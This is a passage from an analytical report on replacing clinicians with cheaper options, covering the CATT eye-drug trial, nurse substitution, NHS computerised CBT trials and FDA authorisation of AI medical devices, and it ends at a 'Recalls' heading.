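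CATT randomly assigned 1,208 patients to one of the two drugs, given either every month or only when a monthly examination found signs of active disease. The doctors and the people who tested vision didn't know which drug a patient was getting. The non-inferiority margin was 5 letters on an eye chart, or one line.

After a year of monthly injections, patients on bevacizumab could read 8.0 more letters than at the start, and patients on ranibizumab 8.5 more. The bevacizumab cost $595 per patient and the ranibizumab $23,400. After two years, with both schedules combined, bevacizumab patients had gained 1.4 fewer letters than ranibizumab patients (95% confidence interval, 3.7 fewer to 0.8 more). According to the institute, five later trials around the world confirmed that the drugs preserve vision equally well.

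Side effects are less settled. In the first year of CATT, 24.1% of bevacizumab patients and 19.0% of ranibizumab patients had a serious medical event outside the eye, usually one that put them in hospital. The extra events were spread over many kinds of illness, most of which doctors hadn't linked to drugs of this type, so they may have been due to chance. Pooling more trials hasn't resolved the question:

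- A safety review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, covered nine trials and 3,665 people. It found no clear difference, with a relative risk of 1.08 and an interval from 0.90 to 1.31, as summarised in *What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about interventions for age-related macular degeneration?*
- A separate meta-analysis, *Anti-vascular endothelial growth factor for neovascular age-related macular degeneration*, found a relative risk of 1.18 at one year, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.39.

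These intervals overlap heavily, and a risk increase of about 10% is consistent with both. Neither analysis found a difference in deaths, but the Cochrane estimate is compatible with anything from 22% fewer deaths to 57% more.

CATT also tested giving fewer injections as a way to save money. Over two years, patients treated only as needed gained 2.4 fewer letters of vision than patients treated monthly (confidence interval 0.1 to 4.8 fewer). For ranibizumab, the as-needed schedule saved about $19,600 per patient over the two years. Switching to monthly bevacizumab saved about $43,600, and its average result was better than that of as-needed ranibizumab.

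The first-year results contain a small example of the drift described earlier. Monthly bevacizumab and as-needed ranibizumab were each equivalent to monthly ranibizumab. As-needed bevacizumab combined both cost-saving changes, and its comparison with monthly ranibizumab was inconclusive. By the second year, patients on as-needed bevacizumab had gained 5.0 letters, compared with 8.8 for those on monthly ranibizumab.

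Bevacizumab comes in vials sized for cancer patients, so someone has to divide it into tiny doses for the eye. CATT paid a sterile facility to do this. A payer that switches its members to the cheaper drug depends on ordinary pharmacies to do it without contamination, a risk that the trial's equal results don't measure.

### Nurses in place of doctors

Health systems have often given doctors' work to nurses, who cost less to train and employ. In the United States the usual replacement is a nurse practitioner, a nurse with advanced training who can diagnose and prescribe. A 2000 trial by Mundinger and colleagues randomly assigned primary care patients to nurse practitioners or doctors and found similar results after six months.

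In an editorial in the same issue of the journal, the physician Harold Sox called the evidence that nurse practitioners and doctors are interchangeable "far from convincing", as AAFP reported. He objected that six months was too short and that the trial hadn't tested how well nurse practitioners diagnose illness or handle patients with several complex problems. AAFP represents family doctors, who compete with nurse practitioners for this work, but the objection is sound, because a patient whose diabetes is already diagnosed and stable will probably do well for six months with any competent clinician.

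The results of later trials mostly matched Mundinger's. Cochrane's *Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care* reviewed 18 randomised trials published up to 2017. Nurses' patients probably had slightly better blood pressure and were slightly more satisfied, and their other health outcomes were probably similar. Slightly fewer of them may have died, though the evidence for that is weak.

In many of these trials the nurses could ask a doctor for help, so the results apply to nurses with that support. Trials of assistive AI have the same limitation. Cochrane also couldn't establish whether using nurses saved money, which was the reason many countries were interested. Nurses had longer consultations and their patients came back slightly more often, so the extra time may have offset part of the saving on salaries.

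The results were worse in emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration (VA), the US government's health service for former soldiers. In *The Productivity of Professions*, Chan and Chen (2022) studied visits from 2017 to early 2020, soon after the VA let nurse practitioners work independently. The data covered 1.1 million cases, 156 nurse practitioners and 1,348 doctors at 44 sites, according to *Productivity varies between physicians and NPs, economists suggest* in Becker's Hospital Review.

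A department may send its sickest patients to doctors, so simply comparing doctors' patients with nurse practitioners' patients would be unfair. Chan and Chen instead used differences in patients' chances of seeing a nurse practitioner that had little to do with how ill they were. This approximates random assignment, provided that those differences affect patients only by changing who treats them.

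On average, the nurse practitioners used more resources, and more of their patients had a preventable hospital stay within 30 days. In an early draft, Chan and Chen estimated increases of 11% in time in the department and 7% in medical costs. An earlier abstract of *The Productivity of Professions* concluded that the extra costs exceeded the savings from nurse practitioners' lower pay, which would mean the VA lost money by employing them.

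Professional groups reacted predictably. AMA's *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED* praised the study's method, while the Emergency Nurses Association objected to it, according to *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*. Neither reaction helps much in judging whether the study is right. A better reason for caution is that the nurse practitioners were few and new to independent work, so their results might have improved with experience.

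The VA findings are compatible with the primary care trials, in which much of the work was follow-up of known conditions, often with a doctor available. Emergency patients arrive undiagnosed, so the VA's nurse practitioners had to diagnose them and could treat them independently. Sox said the 2000 trial had not tested these abilities. In line with this, Chan and Chen found that the gap between nurse practitioners and doctors depended on how complex and severe the case was.

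They also found that clinicians varied more within each profession than the professions differed on average, so some nurse practitioners outperformed many doctors. A manager can use that variation by choosing the best nurse practitioners and giving them suitable patients. A single software product offers no such choice, since every clinic that buys it gets the same strengths and mistakes.

England has had its own dispute about physician associates, who do some of a doctor's work after much shorter training. The health service had employed them for years before the government asked Gillian Leng, a former head of NICE, to review whether this was safe. Her 2025 review found the research too limited to settle the question, and no convincing case for either abolishing the role or leaving it unchanged. She recommended renaming them physician assistants, so that patients wouldn't mistake them for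 doctors, and restricting their work with undiagnosed patients. The government accepted her recommendations. The concern was again about undiagnosed patients, although in England it rested more on individual cases and professional judgement than on measured outcomes.

### Medication in place of psychotherapy

Care can also change without any payer deciding to replace it. In 2010 Olfson and Marcus documented a shift in American outpatient mental health care from psychotherapy towards medication alone. Payment is an obvious explanation, since a psychiatrist paid fee-for-service can fit several short prescribing visits into the time of one therapy session. Patients may also have preferred pills, and family doctors, who don't offer therapy, had become comfortable prescribing newer antidepressants. All of these would produce the same national trend, so we can't tell how much of the shift was due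 to payment without comparing similar patients whose doctors were paid differently. Counting treatments also doesn't show whether patients did worse. This evidence is the weakest among these cases, but the change it describes is the one most like replacing a therapist with an app.

### Where the cheaper option was safe

| Change | Best comparison | Effect on patients | Effect on costs |
|---|---|---|---|
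| Three-prescription cap | Another state, before, during and after | More emergency care and nursing home admissions | Extra care cost 17 times the drug savings |
| Fixed hospital payments | Earlier patients; hospitals whose prices fell or rose | Similar six-month mortality, more unstable discharges | Slower growth |
| Bevacizumab for ranibizumab | Randomised trials | Similar vision, side effects disputed | About $22,800 saved per patient in a year |
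| Nurses in primary care | 18 randomised trials | Similar or slightly better health | Unknown |
| Nurse practitioners in VA emergency care | Near-random assignment | More preventable hospital stays | Higher |

The New Hampshire cap, which imposed a rigid limit on fragile patients, did the most obvious harm. But Medicare's hospital patients were fragile too, since almost 30% of them died within six months. One important difference is that fixed payment let doctors decide who could safely go home early, while the cap applied to a patient's fourth drug whether it was a sleeping pill or an antipsychotic. Arkansas softened its cap by considering extensions to six drugs for people at risk of being institutionalized.

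The substitutions tested in randomised head-to-head trials came out best, but this doesn't show that trials make a substitution safe, because some of the pattern is selection. Researchers tend to run such trials on replacements they already expect to work, and to study a policy afterwards when they suspect it did damage. A trial is also almost the only way to show convincingly that nothing was lost, so a harmless change without one would stay in the "unknown" column.

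Doctors had also been injecting bevacizumab into patients' eyes for years before the CATT results came out. If it had turned out to be worse, many patients would already have lost sight. The risk was limited because an eye chart shows within months whether the treatment is working, and a doctor can go back to the other drug at the next injection. A health service that has dismissed its therapists can't reverse that decision as quickly.

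The narrow budget was misleading in both cases where costs rose. New Hampshire saved on drugs and the VA saved on salaries, but each paid more for the care that followed. A payer that judges therapy software by the therapist hours it saves could make the same mistake, especially if the patients are severely ill and the software cannot transfer them to a person.

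## Computerised therapy for depression in the NHS

NICE first recommended therapy software for depression in 2006, when these programs followed a fixed script. They delivered cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment in which patients learn to question unhelpful thoughts and change the habits that keep them depressed or anxious. A human therapist usually needs six to eight sessions to treat mild or moderate depression with CBT.

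Beating the Blues, a commercial program, replaced those sessions with a 15-minute video and eight weekly computer sessions of about an hour, with homework in between. Patients usually worked through it at their general practitioner's (GP's) surgery. After each session, the program sent the GP a report on the patient's symptoms, including any suicidal thoughts.

The NHS wanted the software because it was short of therapists. NICE's *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy for depression and anxiety* (2006) describes heavy demand, long waits and some areas with very few trained staff. In 1995 GPs referred only 9% of patients with mental health problems to a specialist service. So for most people, the realistic alternative to the software was whatever their GP could offer.

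### One published trial and a cost model

NICE turned down computerised CBT in 2002. An evidence review, *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy for depression and anxiety* (2002), concluded that the software seemed to save therapists' time but found no evidence that it worked better than self-help books. The only economic evidence came from the products' sponsors.

By 2006 NICE had more data from a trial of Beating the Blues with 274 patients. Those who used the program were 0.65 standard deviations less depressed afterward than those who got their GP's usual treatment, a fairly large effect. But only about two thirds of patients completed the six-month assessment. A second trial was unpublished and confidential, so NICE couldn't report its results. On this evidence NICE recommended the program for mild and moderate depression, and suggested that local services check whether they were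 offering it to every such patient.

The economic case also came from the published trial. Over eight months, each Beating the Blues patient cost the health service £40 more than a patient in usual care, but had 89.7 days free of depression compared with 61. Economists valued a depressed day at 0.59 of a healthy one, so the 28.7 extra depression-free days were worth about 0.032 QALY, which gives a cost of £1,250 per QALY. NICE's assessors built their own 18-month model and estimated £1,801 per QALY, or £4,961 if each patient took the course only once.

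These prices are very low for a year of full health, but both calculations used the same trial's estimate of the software's benefit. The assessors also assumed that 37 or 38 patients would use each licensed copy. If the software did nothing for ordinary patients, a cheaper licence wouldn't make it good value.

Neither calculation compared Beating the Blues with a therapist. NICE did have such comparisons for anxiety disorders. The assessors estimated that treating panic and phobias with a therapist instead of a program called FearFighter would cost £17,608 per extra QALY. NICE accepted that therapists would be the better choice on this estimate, but it still recommended FearFighter as an option because the therapists' advantage was uncertain. The randomised trial had lost 30 patients by the one-month follow-up, and almost twice as many had dropped out of FearFighter as out of therapy. Weak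 evidence therefore helped FearFighter, whereas NICE rejected a similar program for obsessive-compulsive disorder after a larger trial found that therapists got better results.

### The REEACT trial

NICE's research priorities in 2006 included trials by independent researchers, according to Digital Health's *NICE backs computerised cognitive behaviour therapy*. The UK's public health research funder commissioned one, called REEACT, in 2008. In 2009, without waiting for the results, NICE extended its endorsement to any computerised CBT that met its quality criteria.

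*Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care* (Gilbody, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) reports the REEACT trial of 691 adults from 83 GP practices, all with PHQ-9 scores of 10 or more. The researchers randomly assigned them to Beating the Blues, MoodGYM (a free program from the Australian National University) or usual GP care alone. Everyone could still get antidepressants, counselling or a referral to a therapist, so the trial tested the software as an addition to usual care. Technicians phoned the software users each week to encourage them and fix technical problems. The main outcome was the share of patients who still scored 10 or more after four months.

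| | Beating the Blues | MoodGYM | Usual GP care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 210 | 242 | 239 |
| Still depressed at 4 months | 50% | 49% | 44% |
| Still depressed at 12 months | 35% | 30% | 40% |
| Still depressed at 24 months | 42% | 34% | 39% |
| Patients who finished the program | 31 | 29 | n/a |

Neither program beat usual care at four months. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of still being depressed were 1.19 times as high with Beating the Blues as with GP care alone (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.88), and 0.98 times as high with MoodGYM (0.62 to 1.56). Those intervals are compatible with a modest benefit, but the average scores allow only a smaller one. Beating the Blues patients scored 0.72 points worse than the GP-only group (interval 1.90 points worse to 0.46 better). In standard deviations the effect was −0.08, compared with 0.65 in the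 trial NICE had relied on, although the two trials used different questionnaires.

About a quarter of patients had dropped out by four months, which leaves some doubt about the result. MoodGYM patients also did better than the GP-only group at 12 months, by 1.6 points, but the difference was no longer statistically significant at 24 months. Gilbody and colleagues found this hard to interpret, because the benefits of such programs usually appear early.

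Patients in all three groups improved a lot, with average scores falling from about 17 to between 8 and 10 in four months. A company that tracked only its own users could have truthfully advertised an improvement of about 7 points, even though patients without the software improved about as much.

REEACT also shows how a non-inferiority result can mislead. The researchers tested whether MoodGYM was "not worse" than Beating the Blues, with a margin of 15 percentage points in the share of patients who recovered. MoodGYM met this standard at four months. That result is useful to a payer choosing between a free program and an expensive one, but Beating the Blues itself had no detectable benefit.

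### Why the results were so different

Most REEACT patients barely used the software. About 80% logged in at least once, but the median user of Beating the Blues completed two of its eight sessions, and the median MoodGYM user completed one of six. Only 18% of those who started Beating the Blues finished it. On average, patients answered about three of the technicians' calls and spent about six minutes on them in total. Many told researchers it was hard to keep logging in while depressed.

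The developers of Beating the Blues led the earlier trial, so bias may be one reason for its better result. But the service they tested was also different. A health professional was there in person to make sure patients worked through the program, while REEACT's patients mostly used it at home. A payer that buys the software without on-site supervision is therefore buying a different service from the one tested in the earlier trial.

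Gilbody and colleagues attribute the failure to low use rather than to an ineffective therapy. They may be right, but their trial can't prove it, because people who finish a course differ from people who give up. The cause matters more to a developer than to a payer, which has to pay for everyone who gets a licence.

Another explanation is that the patients were too ill. An editorial quoted by Price (2015), *Computer CBT programmes for depression ‘of no benefit’*, argued that the patients had worse symptoms than people who usually get guided self-help, and that the software would probably remain useful. NICE had recommended Beating the Blues only for mild and moderate depression. But use was low at every level of severity in REEACT, and GPs were evidently willing to offer the programs to sicker patients.

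### Adding a person on the phone

The same group then tested whether better human support would help. Gilbody, Brabyn and colleagues (2017), in *Telephone-supported computerised cognitive–behavioural therapy*, gave MoodGYM to 369 people with depression and randomly assigned 187 to receive eight phone calls as well. The callers were graduates with one day of training and a clinical supervisor. They spent the first call, of 30 to 40 minutes, explaining CBT and helping the patient set goals. In later calls, of 10 to 20 minutes, they worked on whatever was stopping the patient from using the program. The other 182 patients got only a helpline number and a booklet.

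After four months, patients who got the calls scored 1.9 points better on the PHQ-9 than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.3). Among patients still in the trial, 36% of those who got calls remained depressed, compared with 52% of those who didn't. At 12 months the difference in scores was 0.9 points and no longer statistically significant. Many people recover from depression within a year anyway, so the calls seem to have sped up recovery, which is still a benefit.

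These patients were as ill as those in the first trial, with an average starting score of 16.6, so severity alone doesn't explain why REEACT failed. Gilbody and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of individual patients' data to support low-intensity treatment across the range of severity.

Only 19% of patients who received the calls finished all five main sessions, compared with 10% of the others. Some of the benefit may have come from talking to a sympathetic person every week. The trial had no group that received calls without the software, so nobody can tell how much MoodGYM contributed.

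Other research also favours guidance. Reviews that pool trials find small effects for unguided programs and moderate effects for guided ones, and some researchers claim that guided programs work as well as face-to-face therapy. Comparing results across trials is risky because the guided trials may have differed in other ways, and most trials recruited volunteers through advertisements or the internet. Trials that compare guided and unguided programs directly are better evidence, but a review found only three small ones in depression before Gilbody's.

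The evidence supports a cheaper form of human care more than it supports software alone. A full set of calls took one and a half to three hours of a support worker's time, and the worker needed far less training than a therapist. That could save a good deal of money, but much less than a program that needs no staff would.

### NICE's conditional approvals

NICE's later advice fits this evidence. In its current depression guideline, NICE advises services to consider guided self-help, including digital programs, first for most people with less severe depression, and treatments with more therapist contact first for more severe cases.

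NICE's *Digitally enabled therapies for adults with depression* (2023) initially accepted three products: Beating the Blues, Deprexis and Space from Depression. NICE used a new, faster process that lets the NHS use promising products while companies collect more evidence. Patients may use the three products only within NHS Talking Therapies, the health service's programme for anxiety and depression. A clinician must assess each patient first, and a trained practitioner then checks in every week or two and arranges more intensive care if the patient gets worse.

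NICE's committee considered 32 studies of these and competing products. Fourteen were randomised trials, but most of the comparative studies tested the software against a waiting list or usual care rather than the treatments Talking Therapies offers. Thirteen had no comparison group, so they couldn't separate the software's effect from natural recovery like that seen in REEACT. Few studies reported harms.

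The economic model suggested that the products could be worth their cost in less severe depression, but that other standard treatments were more likely to be the best value. It left out training and set-up costs. The cost of treating people whom the software hadn't helped was one of the biggest influences on the result.

NICE asked for data on recovery, relapse, deterioration, harms, how many patients stop and why, and the amount and grade of staff time each patient needs. These requests cover most of what the 2006 decision lacked. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for digitally enabled therapies for adults with depression* makes companies responsible for providing the data within three years. NICE prefers randomised trials where they are practical, and will withdraw its guidance if companies don't meet the conditions.

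Two of the three depression products didn't last that long. NICE removed Beating the Blues in February 2024 because the company behind it had stopped trading, and Deprexis in January 2025 because it was no longer available in the UK. By June 2026 only Space from Depression was left, still with a conditional recommendation. The NHS could manage without the other two because it had kept its therapists.

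The anxiety guidance has lasted better. In June 2026 NICE still listed five products, for conditions including post-traumatic stress disorder, social anxiety and body dysmorphic disorder. It requires human support for all of them, and the more intensive treatments need a fully trained therapist.

### What conversational AI might change

The programs in REEACT gave patients no individual feedback on their sessions. Conversational AI can answer a patient's questions, fit the exercises to their problems and message them when they stop turning up, which is much of what the callers did in the telephone trial. If an AI did this equally well, support would cost almost nothing, and the main reason for low use might disappear.

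Knowles, Lovell and colleagues (2015) interviewed 36 REEACT participants for *Patient experience of computerised therapy for depression in primary care*. Some couldn't accept therapy without human contact, while others liked the anonymity and flexibility of a computer. Conversational AI might suit those who liked the computer even better than the old programs did. It is harder to guess whether it would satisfy those who wanted human contact, because a chatbot can imitate conversation but may not make people feel that somebody expects them to continue.

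The REEACT trials tested human encouragement but none of these AI features. In 2023 NICE found limited evidence for Wysa, an AI-based app with a chatbot, and no relevant evidence for Iona Mind, which uses machine learning to adapt its program to each person. It restricted both to research, and that restriction still applied in June 2026. Trials of generative AI therapy have begun, but 37% of adults have already used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, according to research cited by the UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026). In November 2026 the MHRA started a project with NICE to work out how to evaluate such tools.

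Researchers could build on the telephone trial by giving everyone the same program and randomly assigning them to calls from a person, support from an AI, or neither. Human calls added a benefit of only 1.9 points in the telephone trial, so the non-inferiority margin would have to be well below 1.9.

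## What the FDA requires, and what authorized AI devices have shown

NICE had one published trial of Beating the Blues when it recommended the program in 2006. In the United States, an AI device can reach the market without any trial, because the FDA usually asks only whether the device is equivalent to an older one. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counted about 1,600 authorized AI devices, more of them in radiology than in any other field.

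### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most AI products fall into class II, the middle one. A maker's route to authorization depends on the device's class and on whether a similar device is already on the market.

The 510(k) route is for devices with a similar predecessor, which the FDA calls a predicate. The maker shows that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate, and that its technology is either the same or differs in ways that raise no new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. If the technology differs, the maker also supplies test results to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. For example, the maker of software that marks possible tumours on scans might test it on a few hundred stored scans with known diagnoses. The FDA can ask for a clinical study, but the route doesn't require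 one.

De Novo is for a low- or moderate-risk device that has no suitable predicate. The maker has to show that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective, and that rules short of premarket approval can control its risks. The FDA may write special rules for the new type of device, such as requiring clinical testing. The device can then serve as a predicate for others, which can go through 510(k) but must also follow the special rules.

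Premarket approval is for class III devices, which could do the most harm. The maker must provide scientific evidence, normally from clinical studies, that its own device is safe and effective, not just equivalent to an older one.

Few AI devices take the two harder routes, De Novo and premarket approval. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. Of these, 877 came through 510(k), 22 through De Novo and two through premarket approval, and the other two were exempt. None of the routes requires a maker to compare its device with the clinician it might replace.

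### How a chain of equivalence carries a gap forward

Suppose program A gets De Novo authorization because it finds 85% of the tumours on a set of stored scans. Nobody tests whether patients live longer when their doctors use it. Program B finds 86% and gets clearance as equivalent to A. Program C finds 85% and gets clearance as equivalent to B. Accuracy has held roughly steady, whereas depression scores drifted downward in the earlier example of three therapy products. But C now has two authorized predecessors and perhaps a decade of sales behind it, and there is still no evidence that any of the three programs helps patients.

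About a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) trace back through their predicates to devices without AI, according to Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. Windecker and colleagues point out that a maker can also use a predicate that another company has voluntarily recalled. This matters much more if the recall was for a faulty algorithm than if it was for a weak battery.

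Good evidence can also pass down the chain. If a trial had shown that A saves lives, C would probably save lives too, provided it was as accurate and doctors used it in the same way. A payer considering a 510(k) product can therefore search back through its predicates for one tested on patients.

Software that replaces a clinician has a different intended use from software that assists one, so the first product of its kind should need De Novo authorization. Later products of that kind can use the 510(k) pathway. The evidence the FDA requires for the first autonomous product for a task therefore matters more than the evidence it requires for later ones.

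### Software that the FDA doesn't review

In 2016 Congress excluded some software from the legal definition of a medical device, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that helps with clinical decisions is excluded if it meets four criteria, according to the law firm Haynes Boone (2026). It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as a patient's records, and it must give its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the reasons for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

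The FDA loosened its policy in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, exempt software could offer a list of treatments but not pick one. The agency now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. Another law firm, Covington (2026), notes that the FDA hasn't changed its reading of the statute and hasn't defined "clinically appropriate". Makers will have to judge for themselves when the exception applies.

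The same policy can cover some documentation tools. For example, software may draft a summary with a specific diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, as long as a clinician checks the summary and the software doesn't analyse the scan itself.

The FDA also revised its policy on wellness products. It doesn't intend to focus on low-risk products that measure signs such as blood pressure or blood glucose, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Makers must limit their claims to general wellness and avoid naming diseases, as Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises. For example, a watch can report blood pressure to people interested in fitness, but its maker can't advertise it for managing hypertension.

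According to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size. The agency's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". A day later the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, as Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports.

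Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* argues that none of this amounts to wholesale deregulation. That seems right for AI that fully replaces clinical care, because the decision-support exemption requires a clinician who can check the recommendation, so an app that tells patients to change their own doses can't use it.

A payer could still use exempt software to partly replace clinical care. Nurses count as health professionals, so a clinic could replace a doctor with a nurse who follows the software's single recommendation and formally makes each decision. Under the exemption, the nurse is assumed to have the time and training to review the software's reasons, but the FDA doesn't inspect clinics to check this.

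### Changing a product after authorization

A maker normally needs to file a new FDA submission before it makes a significant change to a device. For software it expects to update often, it can instead include a predetermined change control plan in the original submission. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test each one, and what results a new version must achieve. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can release any version that passes.

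The first plans appeared as early as 2020, years before Congress explicitly authorized them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A plan covers only the changes it lists. It might list retraining eye-scan software on pictures from a new camera, but letting the software diagnose another disease or act without a clinician would normally need a new submission.

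How far performance can fall over repeated updates depends on how the plan sets its pass mark. If every new version must find at least 87% of diseased eyes on a test set that the maker can't train on, performance should still be at least 87% after ten updates, although a slightly worse version could pass by chance. If the plan instead allows each version to be 1 point worse than the last, ten updates could lower performance by 10 points.

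### Generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text or images in response to almost any input, doesn't fit this system well. Makers usually test software on a representative sample of its possible inputs and outputs. Generative AI may have too many for this to be practical, according to an FDA statement quoted by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

In November 2025 the FDA's digital health advisory committee met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. Mondaq reported that the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices by then, but none for a mental health condition. The few digital mental health products it had authorized were mostly non-AI programs that doctors prescribe alongside other care. The maker of a chatbot therapist would therefore struggle to find a predicate.

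The FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026 with 26 questions for the public. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as a request for early input, not draft guidance or a change of policy. For now, generative AI products go through the same regulatory routes as other devices.

The paper suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of its examples:

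| What the software does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a patient what to do | Use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Whether to seek emergency care for chest pain; how to adjust insulin |
| Acts on its own | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't make it less directive in this scheme. The FDA is also considering errors in both directions when software is used to decide who needs more care, according to the law firm Hall Render (2026). Sending too few people to hospital delays treatment, while sending too many causes anxiety and unnecessary care. A payer would notice the unnecessary care sooner, because it pays for that care immediately.

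To test the software, the FDA is considering an approach similar to how doctors are assessed, as Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported. The maker would first run the finished product through tests of safety, clinical skill and reliability, including whether it recognises emergencies and resists attempts to push it outside its role. Next would come some form of clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five methods, from the least to the most demanding:

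- running the software on records of past patients
- running it alongside real care without showing anyone its answers
- testing it on actors who play patients
- having clinicians judge its answers in real cases
- a prospective study, which might be randomised

The paper says that not every device would need a prospective study.

Passing a medical exam is weaker evidence of competence for software than for a doctor. An exam samples a small part of what a doctor needs to know, and it works because people who pass usually have many related abilities it doesn't test. They have also spent years treating patients under supervision. Software can pass the same exam and still fail in ways no doctor would, so someone has to check that high scores predict good results for patients.

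When a question has no single correct answer, the paper suggests comparing the software with a panel of clinicians or with the median clinician in practice. The median is a reasonable standard for a payer that wants to maintain the care people get today. Suppose five clinicians see equal numbers of patients and make serious errors with 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 15% of them. The median error rate is 3% and the average is 5%, so software that matches the median would reduce errors overall, although patients of the two best clinicians would be worse off.

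The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. TEMPO, its pilot linked to Medicare's ACCESS scheme, already lets some products reach patients before authorization. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get clearance, strongly favours this approach. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one population and can bankrupt a company before the product earns anything, while monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use.

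Monitoring is good at finding errors that are visible in the output, such as a dose ten times too high. It is much worse at finding a small rise in strokes, because that requires comparing patients with similar patients who kept their clinicians. A payer that replaces all the clinicians at once will have no such comparison group. Monitoring can replace some of the testing before launch only if the payer introduces the software gradually and keeps a comparison group.

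Generative products may also change without any action by their makers, because many run on models that other companies supply and update. The FDA holds the maker responsible for evaluating the finished device, and asks how makers should detect changes in the underlying model. The agency suggests that model suppliers could voluntarily send it confidential information for device makers to cite.

In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc's software through 510(k), an existing route. According to Innolitics, a language model conducts the conversation, but a fixed protocol controls the medical decisions and a clinician supervises. This design is much easier to test than a model that chooses the treatment itself.

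The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, RAPS's *GenAI* reported. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for their products' safety and performance (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). These groups have an obvious interest in avoiding liability, but they are right that a clinician can't easily evaluate a model somebody else built. When the software replaces a clinician, that clinician is no longer there to check it.

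The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the risk scheme with refinements in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), and warned that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. Its members include device makers and employers that pay for health coverage, so it represents both sellers and buyers. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the FDA has made AI guidance a priority for its 2027 fiscal year, but Covington thinks a formal policy on generative AI could still take months or years.

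### What the audits found

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials of every AI device the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025. They collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, searched for related publications and read the registrations. They found registered trials for 34 devices, or 2.5%. Only three devices had a trial whose main outcome directly concerned patients' health, such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

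Two other audits relied on the FDA's public documents:

| Devices examined | Evidence of a study | Randomised trials | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 691, cleared by July 2023 | 368 gave a study design | 6 | 3 |
| 903, listed by August 2024 | 505 reported a clinical study | 12 | Not counted |
| 1,357, authorized by December 2025 | 34 had registered trials | Not counted | 3 |

Lin and colleagues audited 691 devices and found six randomised trials. Their abstract reports this as 1.6%, which is the share of the 368 devices whose summaries gave a study design. The share of all 691 devices is 0.9%. Windecker and colleagues audited 903 devices. The makers of 218 stated that they had done no clinical study, and the makers of another 180 didn't make clear whether they had. The remaining 505 devices had a reported clinical study, but about half of these reports didn't give the study's design.

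The two counts of three are less consistent than they look because they define patient outcomes differently. Lin and colleagues included vital signs, while Abulibdeh and colleagues excluded bodily measurements unless the study linked them to clinical results. Under the stricter rule, a large trial showing only that software lowers blood pressure wouldn't count, although blood pressure is a well-supported surrogate for clinical results.

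The number of trials also depends on where researchers look. An earlier audit by Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found 22 randomised trials (MedTech Dive) among 521 devices (Digital Watch, *Study reveals gaps in AI medical device validation*), more than Windecker's group found among 903 devices.

Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed trials, including manufacturers' unpublished studies. Their method is especially likely to miss trials done after clearance, because an FDA summary can't link to a trial that hasn't been registered yet. They also appear to have missed MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden of breast-screening software that the FDA has cleared. They cite an early MASAI report but record no trial that took place in a single country outside the United States.

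The paper also makes an error in the other direction, describing the 34 trials as prospective when its own breakdown classes four as retrospective. Three is therefore best read as the number of devices that this search could connect to outcome trials, and the true number is higher. It would have to be many times higher to change the general picture, since even 30 devices would be only about 2% of the total.

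Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials found, and most trials were small, with 25 enrolling 500 people or fewer. In 28, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate measure. Only three dealt with treatment, the part of a clinician's work where a correct answer is hardest to define in advance.

### Recalls

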